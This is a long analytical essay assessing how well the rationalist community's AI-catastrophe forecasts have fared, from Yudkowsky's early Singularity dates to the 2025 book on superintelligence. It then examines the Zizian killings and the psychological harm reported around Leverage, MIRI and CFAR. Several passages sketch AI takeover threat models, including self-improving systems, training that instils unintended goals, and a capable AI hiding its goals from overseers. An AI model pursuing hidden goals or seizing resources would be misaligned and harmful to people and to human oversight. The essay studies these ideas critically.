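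Four of the five ideas on the list came from one transhumanist picture of the future, and a person who accepted that picture would have found all four persuasive. Many advocates of cryonics expected nanotechnology to repair the patients and a superintelligence to invent the nanotechnology. Both technologies were also counted among the existential risks. The successes and failures of the five ideas are therefore closer to two independent results than to five.

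The list also omits natural pandemics and Bitcoin, which had already been running for more than a year and a half. Newsome did put protection against bioterrorism on a second list, of ideas that he had not yet taken seriously enough. A third list, of ideas that he had been too slow to take seriously, included parallel universes and attacks that use an electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics.

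One success out of five would be a very good rate for strange ideas. But the concern about AI has so far won over experts without being proved right, and a sample of five could easily include one success by luck.

The group did not commit equally to every idea it took seriously, which counts in its favour. Its members built an institute around AI, but no comparable one around nanotechnology or economic collapse. This would be evidence of good judgement as well as boldness if they had compared the five ideas and chosen the best. But Yudkowsky had settled on the Singularity long before he founded LessWrong, and most of the people who later examined the other ideas there joined after he had made that choice.

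## How confident the forecasts of AI catastrophe were, and how they have fared

Newsome's list is hard to grade because he gave no dates or probabilities. Yudkowsky gave one or both for many of his early forecasts, and nearly all of those dates have passed.

### The early dates

In "Staring Into The Singularity", the essay he announced in 1996, Yudkowsky reasoned from computing speed. Suppose that speed doubles every two years, and that machines as capable as people then take over the research. Their speed doubles after two years. Working twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. The total time in years is

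*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4*

after which the speed would be infinite. The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, however fast the machines already are. In a version of the essay that the blogger Papworth quotes, Yudkowsky compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power and found that the numbers matched in 2021. He added that he would like to do it sooner.

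*The Plan to Singularity* gave a longer set of dates, each a guess at when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies came first. Yudkowsky expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved that last date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world unless somebody intervened.

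The whole range has passed without the technology. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% ranges miss one time in twenty, so a single miss does not prove that Yudkowsky was overconfident. But his strategy depended on this range. He wanted to speed up AI because he expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before it. He had a sensible rule against using such calculations when small changes in the assumptions would change the advice, but the rule did not apply to his figures, which left only a small chance that nanotechnology would take longer than AI. If his range had run to 2060, he could not have known which would come first, and the case for hurrying would have been much weaker.

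Yudkowsky based the nanotechnology dates partly on expert opinion. Eric Drexler, the leading expert and the engineer who popularised the idea, had suggested 2015 in a 1995 magazine article, and Yudkowsky made the date earlier. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that Drexler came last when someone graded seven futurists on forecasts they had made in 1995. He had predicted complete nanotechnological assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026.

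By January 2001, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in about 2008. A reader on the Extropians list, who remembered his previous estimates of 2035 and 2025, asked what had changed. Yudkowsky replied that he had worked out how to build an AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He also thought the brain needed so much hardware only because its neurons are slow, which cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Nanotechnology, he said, had moved faster than he expected. Finally, he now asked when he would need to act to do something before the Singularity, instead of how absurd it was to imagine collecting a state pension. That last change gives an earlier date without any new evidence about AI. He allowed that the Singularity might take until 2020, but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

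Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected these and other misses in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). One is a 2001 prediction that the institute's own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, although the original text called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unfavorable examples, that a full list would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he wrote some of them. He thought they still counted because Yudkowsky's early belief about nanotechnology closely resembled his later one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky gave a very high probability to near-term doom from a technology that did not yet exist.

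Others with the same picture of the future made less precise forecasts. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity*, and more than four years of it remain.

Yudkowsky later disowned nearly everything he wrote in this period. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled first noticing, in 1997 or 1998, that nanotechnology might end intelligent life on Earth, while he was arguing against some fellow enthusiasts who claimed that people could easily defend themselves against it. He kept his existing plan to build AI as fast as possible, but his aim was now to do it before nanotechnology arrived. He blamed himself for not rethinking all his conclusions at that point, but he did not discuss why he had been so sure of the dates. Garfinkel makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's other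 retrospective essays, which mostly explain why he took so long to see the danger of AI.

By 2021 Yudkowsky did have a general explanation of why such dates fail: people can sometimes predict that a technology will come, but almost never when, at least until it is about two years away. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for around 2010 by projecting when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec got the growth of supercomputers nearly right. But the date also depended on how much researchers would know about building minds and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, and Moravec knew neither. Yudkowsky's explanation is convincing, and it applies equally to the 2021 date in his own essay.

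### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". They debated the question again in person in 2011.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that it will build tools for improving its own tools, keep them in-house, and then suddenly take over much of the world economy. He asked why anyone should believe this. The closest real case he could think of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse in the 1960s partly to make its own work more productive. The team's tools were excellent, but it did not take over anything. Hanson expected AI to advance the same way, with many firms buying and copying one another's improvements. He thought progress depended heavily on computing power and on what he called content,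 the many particular things a system knows.

Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would matter more. In 2011 he described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines some new insights with published research and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He pointed out that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. He also argued that a small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better because they have more relevant knowledge. When Hanson pressed him in 2008 on whether he really expected output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky answered that this would be plausible only at the very end, after years of slower progress and once the AI had nanotechnology.

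Garfinkel finds the argument from the genome weak. The genome may show that about ten million lines of code are enough to specify a mind, but a short program can still need enormous computing power to learn anything. AI has developed in roughly this way. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and most of what such a system can do comes from the data it learned from. The leading companies have also stayed fairly close together. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. The evidence so far favours Hanson on computing power, data and the number of serious competitors.

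He was not right about everything. He praised Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. One general learning method has turned out to work for translation, mathematics and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither man foresaw the training of very large neural networks.

Their main question is still open. AI systems now do a growing share of the programming and some of the research at the companies that make them, so the process the two men argued about has begun in a weak form. So far no company has used it to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky can still argue that the jump will come later, past some threshold nobody has reached. But he expected the insights to come before the large effects on the world, and instead AI became a huge industry before any system could redesign itself without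 help.

### Multiplying the steps

The institute's argument for danger had several steps, and their probabilities multiply just as those of the steps in cryonics do. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of

*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*

Someone can find every step convincing and still have good reason to think the conclusion is probably false.

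In January 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used this arithmetic to work out which estimates are defensible. He divided the Singularity into three steps: people build human-level AI within 100 years, the machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. For each of the first two he would accept any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and for the third any from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the lowest figures and then the highest gives

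*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002*

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73*

A reasonable person could therefore put the probability of the Singularity anywhere from 0.2% to a little over 70%. Nielsen thought both ends were extreme, and that moderate people would estimate between about 1% and 50%.

He excluded figures such as 0.01 and 0.99 because they imply an understanding of minds and machines that nobody had. In an experiment he cites, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. His estimate concerns the Singularity, not catastrophe, so an argument about extinction needs at least one more step. But the estimate counts against both people who called the subject nonsense and people who were sure the Singularity would happen.

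The result depends heavily on how many steps a person lists. If each step's probability is capped at 90%, the conclusion of a three-step argument can have a probability of up to 73%. Dividing the same argument into ten steps lowers that maximum to 35%.

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps without adjusting each one for the success of the earlier steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of about 50%, which multiplies to roughly 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Passing one stage was a sign of strength that should have raised the probability of passing the next, but people find it hard to make this adjustment. If an argument has ten steps, each with a probability of 90%, and a single underlying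 fact decides all of them, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, while multiplying gives 35%.

A list can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Muehlhauser (2012) argued that people underestimate outcomes that can come about in many different ways, and that an intelligence explosion is one of them. If there were three independent routes to a catastrophe and each had a 35% chance, the probability that at least one would happen is

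*1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%*

Muehlhauser relied on a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel. People could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag in which half were red, or on drawing seven in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most preferred to bet on seven in a row, although the chance of that is only 48%. But most preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, which has a 52% chance. So people do underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways, but they also overestimate outcomes that need many steps, and this second error supports the sceptics.

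Separate routes to an AI catastrophe are also unlikely to be independent, because most of them would close if superintelligence proved much harder to build than people expect. A pessimist can use the same arithmetic by listing ten things that all have to go right for humanity to survive superintelligence, giving each a 90% chance, and concluding that humanity will probably die. The method makes assumptions visible, but a person who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which outcome to divide into steps.

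### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether careful argument would bring people's estimates closer together. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or other extinction risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group and then in mixed teams. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

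The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The experts were not a random sample, and people already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend a summer discussing it.

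Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, given a population of eight billion. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how much attention the subject deserves than about whether it deserves any.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, talking to experts and looking for near-term events that would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the most informative event they found was expected to close only a small part of the remaining gap.

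The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe and widespread fall in human well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Their disagreement about this century therefore seems to have been mostly about how fast AI would develop. The sceptics expected it to develop slowly enough for people to adapt.

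### How the forecasts of progress scored

Forecasts of how fast AI will progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In September 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. On all four questions about AI, progress was faster than most participants had expected. The figures below are the average probability that each group gave in 2022 to the result that occurred.

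| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The experts did better on every question, but both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the experts look about 65 times as accurate as the superforecasters, but this repeats the mistake of treating connected events as independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models explains all four results. It is fairer to treat them as close to a single question, on which the experts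 gave the actual outcome two or three times the probability that the superforecasters did. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Yudkowsky did better on the Olympiad. In early 2022 he publicly gave at least a 16% chance to an AI winning gold by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, gave about 8%. A 16% chance still meant that the event would probably not happen, but it was about seven times the superforecasters' average. Garfinkel's list of failures would necessarily leave out a dated forecast like this one.

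According to a summary of *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who are close to the community, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 for 2025, and erred mostly by underestimating AI companies' revenue. The summary attributes the community's successes less to particular predictions than to a willingness to consider odd ideas, which led people such as Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, into successful careers. It also says that a common prejudice against arguments that need several leaps of imagination was wrong about AI. People who remember a community's successes may forget its failures, so this praise is weaker evidence than the tournament's scores.

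These results weaken one popular reason for doubting AI risk, that powerful AI is a long way off. Anyone who gave a low probability of catastrophe for that reason should now give a higher one. The results provide much less evidence about whether powerful AI will kill people. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

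### The near-certainty of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods or knowledge like today's, it will kill every human being. They do not say when this would happen, and they think people can prevent it by not building superintelligence. They call for an international treaty to halt the race towards it.

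Their case differs from the one Yudkowsky made in 2011, when he imagined programmers writing an intelligent program. The book describes companies that grow one by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Nobody writes its goals or can reliably read them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this training produces goals only loosely related to what the trainers intended, and they compare the process with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would take the resources that humans need to live, and humans would not get a second chance.

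The forecasters defend their confidence by separating easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think it is similarly easy to predict that AI will cause a disaster, but hard to predict when or how.

The comparison explains how a person could be certain of an outcome without knowing the route to it, but critics dispute whether AI is like the ice cube. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor guide, because AI developers can test their systems repeatedly, look inside them and train them directly on the behaviour they want. He also argued that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily try to exterminate humanity. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, complained that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in ability but includes little argument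 for one. If AI improves gradually, people can study how weaker systems fail and correct their methods before a failure is fatal. Alexander shared much of the authors' alarm but found their story of how the disaster might happen hard to believe, partly because it depends on a sudden technical breakthrough.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that experience with weak systems may not carry over to one clever enough to hide its goals. This serious worry is one reason many researchers who reject the book's confidence still think the danger is real. But the possibility that the experience won't carry over doesn't establish that it won't. If their conclusion rests on four claims, they must be about 99.7% sure of each, given the ones before, to be 99% sure of the conclusion. They would reply that this is the multiple-stage fallacy again and that there are many ways to fail. That reply works only if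 the ways to fail don't share a doubtful assumption, and nearly all of them depend on the assumption that current methods cannot give a very capable machine acceptable goals.

Most researchers are much less sure. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%. Many respondents expected people to be careful or superintelligence to take a long time, so not all of them were answering the book's question. But those expectations alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and near-certainty.

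Yudkowsky's own estimate has also risen. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky recalls putting the probability of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was writing as if it were close to 100%. In the meantime, the small team in the basement that he expected never appeared, and large companies released their systems to the public gradually. He could fairly say that other things went worse than he had hoped, because the companies raced one another and nobody solved the problem of goals. Still, his growing confidence is unusual, since a forecaster whose scenario changes this much would usually become less sure of the conclusion for a while.

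### Being early and being calibrated

A person can be among the first to notice a danger, because of which ideas they examine, and still badly misjudge its probability. Someone's forecasts are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Yudkowsky about whether AI would end the world by 2030. Since Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended, Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if it did not. The result cannot show whether either man is well calibrated, because calibration cannot be measured from a single event.

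Readers of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argued about which of the two qualities matters more. One commenter wrote that a mixed record is the price of breaking new ground, since people who make no bold claims have no bold mistakes for others to collect. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky's main value to others was in showing them which ideas to take seriously, and they could simply correct for his overconfidence. The commenter gave an example. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind some project and everyone else in the field puts them at 10%. A donor halves his figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight and gives the others 70%. The result is

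*0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2*

This is only twice the 10% the donor would have used without him, and an error of that size rarely changes whether a speculative project is worth funding.

Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky was unusually original. But he thought the community had already agreed that AI risk deserves attention, so the important question now was whether the probability of catastrophe was nearer 5% or 99%. He feared that exaggerated estimates would frighten newcomers, make outsiders dismiss the whole subject and draw money away from other dangers.

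Another commenter calculated how the probability of AI doom affects the value of preventing other catastrophes. Work that stops an engineered plague from ending humanity has lasting value only if AI does not end humanity anyway. Someone who thinks AI doom is 50% likely should therefore halve the value of that work. At 99.99%, the figure the commenter attributed to Yudkowsky, they should divide it by 10,000 and would probably stop funding it.

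## Groups that followed arguments into harm

Critics blame violence and serious psychological harm on the habit of acting on arguments. Six people have died in violence connected with the Zizians, a small group that formed on the edge of the rationalist community. In 2021, former members of two organisations in or near the community published accounts of serious psychological harm.

### The Zizians

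Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for the friends and followers of Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz. LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning techniques and had close ties to MIRI. She and a few friends lived on boats for a time to avoid the area's rents.

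She then fell out with both organisations. In November 2019 four members of the group, wearing robes and masks, blocked the way into a CFAR gathering north of San Francisco, and sheriff's deputies arrested them. In August 2022 companions reported that LaSota had fallen off a boat in San Francisco Bay, and an obituary appeared, but police found her alive within months.

The deaths began that November. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counts six.

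| Date and place | Who died | What prosecutors allege | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her | Two members awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, a member, arranged their deaths | Murder charge in June 2026; she says she is innocent |
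| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Another member killed him | Murder charge |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, a member, opened fire at a traffic stop, and agents fired back | Youngblut pleads not guilty and could face execution |

Lind had been trying to evict tenants who had stopped paying rent. He lost an eye in the first attack and was due to testify about it when he was killed. The man charged with his murder had applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut a few months earlier.

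The Pennsylvania case went cold for years. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that the district attorney admitted there was no "smoking gun" when he announced the murder charge. His evidence includes an enhanced recording from outside the parents' house in which someone says "Mom". Shell casings from the scene also match casings from Michelle Zajko's yard in Vermont. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) reports that investigators say they recovered her list of mistakes, which included failing to pick up the casings at the scene. The district attorney believes that she had help but does not know from whom.

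NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to the Vermont shooting. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. Agents had earlier said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Youngblut's lawyers reply that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided, more than thirty minutes into the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling migrants. That claim affects how far to trust the agents, but it does not by itself contradict the claim that Youngblut fired first. In late September 2026 the judge complained about how slowly the government was handing over its evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

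Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in western Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. Prosecutors describe LaSota as the group's leader, but the federal charge against her is possessing guns while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she chose to defend herself in November 2026. Andy Ngo, a writer who is openly hostile to the group and has followed the court filings closely, reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that no prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings. On 24 November the judge refused to release her before trial and called her a danger and a flight risk, Ngo reports in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*.

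As of February 2026, none of the group's criminal cases had gone to trial. The table's claims about who planned or began the violence are therefore allegations, as is any account of why it happened.

### Never yielding to a threat

LaSota's blog, *Sinceriously*, shows that she accepted the community's case that AI might kill everyone and added the belief that animals matter morally as much as people do. That belief makes meat-eating an atrocity in which nearly everybody takes part. Many philosophers and animal activists hold something close to this view and have never hurt anyone.

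She added stranger ideas of her own, holding that the two hemispheres of the brain are separate people, each of which can be good or not, and that very few humans are good in both. She counted herself among those few. Nobody could test these claims, and they put her in a position to judge everyone else. Her post "Good Group and Pasek's Doom" discusses a reader who had experimented with these ideas and died by suicide in 2018.

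She was also deeply affected by Roko's basilisk. By her own account, she came to believe that hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world, and she resolved to carry on anyway. Both the fear and her defence against it came from Yudkowsky's decision theory, which advises people not to give in to blackmail.

That advice is sound within limits, and a small example shows why. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to publish a secret if his victim refuses. Publishing would cost him $10 in effort and risk, and he would gain nothing from it. If *q* is the probability that the victim pays, his expected profit from making the threat is

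*100q − 10(1 − q)*

This is positive only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A blackmailer will therefore leave alone someone known never to pay, who then loses nothing by refusing.

People who knew LaSota, and critics who have studied her blog, describe a much broader rule. It says that one should never submit to any coercion and should always be ready to escalate, whatever the consequences, to deter others from trying it. The decision theory does not support this rule.

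The blackmailer loses money by carrying out his threat, so he has no reason to make it unless he expects the victim to give in. But a landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent can let the space to someone who does pay, so he gains from the eviction whether or not the tenant would have given in. A tenant's reputation for defiance does not remove the landlord's motive. The same is true of most laws. The police would arrest burglars even if arrests deterred no one, because an arrest also stops the burglar from committing more burglaries.

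The other side must also be able to predict the refusal, as the identical programs can. A border agent who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's views on decision theory, so those views cannot influence his decision to stop it. If the driver then follows a policy of fighting to the death, she bears the full consequences without the deterrence that was supposed to justify the policy.

Even where both conditions hold, the calculation gives the victim a reason to keep her $100 but no reason to attack the blackmailer. A policy of escalating might deter a few more people, but it is disastrous when two people who follow it meet, as when two drivers head straight for each other and neither will swerve. Someone who seriously considers how others will respond to the kind of person she is should also notice that people evict, avoid and imprison those they expect to be violent.

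So LaSota, by others' accounts, kept the theory's conclusion but dropped the conditions that make it true. This mistake is much easier to find than the flaw in Pascal's mugging.

It is unclear whether the theory played any part in the deaths. The first attack on Lind happened during a quarrel over rent. Michelle Zajko was estranged from her parents, and her mother had texted her an apology on the day they died. People who have never heard of decision theory have also committed murder over money and family quarrels. The group's writings make it plausible that its members saw ordinary conflicts as wars in which they must not give way, but no court has examined that explanation.

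### Leverage, MIRI and CFAR

The 2021 accounts involve no killings, and disagreements about them mostly concern causes. The first was about Leverage Research, a non-profit that the philosopher Geoff Anders started in 2011. Leverage wanted to improve the world by first understanding the human mind, and its staff used one another as research subjects. It overlapped with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, though many people in both were suspicious of it. Anders dissolved the original organisation in 2019.

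In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published "My Experience with Leverage Research". She described long sessions in which colleagues searched one another's minds for hidden beliefs and motives. The session leaders could also have power over a member's job and standing, so she found it hard to refuse or to keep anything private. Members came to fear that harmful mental contents, which some called demons, could pass from one person to another. They also believed that their project might be the one that saved the world. She wrote that she had symptoms of trauma long after leaving, and that an agreement about information had discouraged members from speaking about what happened.

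In a public response, Anders expressed regret for what she had gone through. Other former members remembered the place differently. Cathleen, who had worked there for years, defended it that December in "In Defense of Attempting Hard Things". She thought the project had been worthwhile and objected to outsiders who dismissed it as a cult. Both women could be describing their own experience accurately, since a group can treat its members very differently, and people with power over others seldom feel it as strongly as those under it.

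Curzi's post prompted Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to write about her time there and around CFAR. Taylor had a psychotic episode in late 2017 and went to hospital. She described colleagues who expected AI to arrive soon and probably kill everyone. MIRI had become secretive about its research, because a useful discovery might help someone else build a dangerous machine. Taylor came to worry that her own ideas could do terrible harm.

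Many readers disputed the comparison with Leverage. Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had been close to a separate circle around Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, and that this circle was a more likely cause of her breakdown than MIRI. He later added that Vassar disagreed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from a comment thread, and psychosis often has no single cause.

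Little of what Curzi describes required anyone to follow a long argument. Any employer who examined his staff's private thoughts and controlled their careers could do similar damage. Taylor's fear is more closely tied to the habit of taking ideas seriously. If AI will probably kill everyone, and a clever idea might make it arrive sooner, then having clever ideas is dangerous. Each step is reasonable enough, and someone who keeps the conclusion separate from the rest of their thinking will be less troubled by it than someone who doesn't.

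### Arguments or groups

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, looked for a common cause in a 2025 *Asterisk* article, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", which discusses the Zizians, Leverage and the Burning Man camp Black Lotus. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky's essays seem to promise that people can learn to think much better than everyone else and then help save the world. Newcomers who hope for this find a fairly ordinary social scene, and some are then vulnerable to a leader who says that he, unlike the others, can offer what they came for. Brennan also thinks the beliefs themselves matter, because people who have learned to act on arguments will act on bad ones too.

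An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the habit of taking strange ideas seriously the most dangerous belief in effective altruism, echoing Phil Goetz's worry that people may lose the blind spots that keep them from acting on harmful beliefs.

In a June 2023 post, "My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy", Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried to explain the Zizians, Leverage and the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. He suggested that the main cause was people's desire to fit in. In his account, members of a group with unusual standards feel insecure about whether they meet them, so they prove themselves by going a little further than the others. Anyone who finds this alarming leaves. The people who remain are more extreme on average, which raises the standard again. Habryka gave this hypothesis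 a probability of no more than about half.

Departures alone can make a group's average view much more extreme. Suppose ten members hold views from 1 (mild) to 10 (extreme), with an average of 5.5. If the three mildest leave, the average rises to 7, though nobody has changed their mind. If the next three mildest leave too, it rises to 8.5. A newcomer who wants to fit in will then aim for 8.5, even though nobody has offered a new argument.

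The two explanations lead to different predictions about other groups. If the habit were enough on its own, violence should also occur among people who reason alone and stay in contact with ordinary life. At 18, Yudkowsky accepted the possible death of humanity because of an argument, and he responded by writing essays and starting a non-profit. Bostrom, Aaronson and Alexander all spent years thinking about strange ideas and hurt nobody. If isolation and group pressure were enough, similar harm should occur in groups with no interest in formal reasoning, and it does. Members of the Peoples Temple moved to the jungle because they followed a preacher, not a formal argument, and more than 900 of them died at Jonestown in 1978.

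That comparison supports Habryka, but the habit still played a smaller part. Group pressure pushes people towards whatever the group already values. Members of a choir may compete to rehearse the most, but LaSota's circle valued readiness to act on a conclusion that everyone else found monstrous, which made competition among its members far more dangerous. They had also learned from the habit to treat an outsider's horror as a failure to think clearly, and so to dismiss the warning most likely to reach them.

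Mental illness is the hardest factor to judge. Taylor wrote openly about hers. Almost everything said about the Zizians' mental health is speculation by people who never examined them, although one of LaSota's own lawyers questioned whether she was fit to stand trial. Most people with a mental illness are never violent. An illness might make someone easier to isolate, but months of poor sleep, fear and isolation can also make anyone ill, so mental illness may be a result of life in such a group as much as a cause.

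The February 2026 essay "Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism" is mainly about movements that killed on an enormous scale, such as Nazism and Stalinism, and what might happen if fanatics controlled advanced AI. It describes fanatics as absolutely certain, prone to dividing humanity into good and evil, and willing to use violence for their cause. LaSota's blog fits the first two descriptions well, and if the prosecutors are right, some of the people around her fit the third.

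On this account, certainty does more damage than following arguments. The habit as Newsome described it includes asking what follows if an idea is false. Someone who asks this, and remembers how doubtful the conclusion of a long argument can be, has a strong reason not to kill for it. The members of LaSota's circle followed implications a long way but seem to have stopped doubting at the first step. The mass movements in the essay involved even less reasoning, since most of their members obeyed orders or copied their neighbours.

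### How unusual the violence was

Any of these explanations may be explaining less than it seems to, because nobody knows how often such things happen among comparable people. Suppose that 10,000 people have been seriously involved in the rationalist community over ten years. The American murder rate is roughly 6 per 100,000 people a year, so the expected number of killings by 10,000 average Americans in a decade is

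*10,000 × 10 × 6/100,000 = 6*

Prosecutors attribute four killings to Zizians, those of the two Zajkos, Lind and Maland. That count excludes Borhanian, whom Lind shot, and Bauckholt, whom a border agent shot. So the murder rate in the whole community may have been no higher than in the country around it.

But its members are mostly well-educated people with good jobs, who commit far fewer murders than average. If their normal rate is a fifth of the national one, the expected number is 1.2, and four looks high. The four also come from one small circle, so statistically they are closer to a single case, and one case is too few to establish a rate. A critic who looked for the worst thing done by any of 10,000 vegans, programmers or yoga students might have found something just as shocking.

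The same problem affects the breakdowns. International studies find about 27 new cases of psychotic illness a year for every 100,000 adults. At that rate, a community of 1,000 people in the Bay Area would have two or three cases in a decade by chance, and probably more, since such illnesses usually begin in early adulthood. A handful of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the ideas caused them. The ideas may still have done harm, though, and Taylor and Curzi describe particular mechanisms that one can check without a base rate.

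### Rules that hold against good arguments

In October 2008, seven or eight years before LaSota arrived in California, Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard against this sort of reasoning. He argued in a series of posts that people should adopt "ethical injunctions", rules against certain harmful acts that hold even when breaking them seems right.

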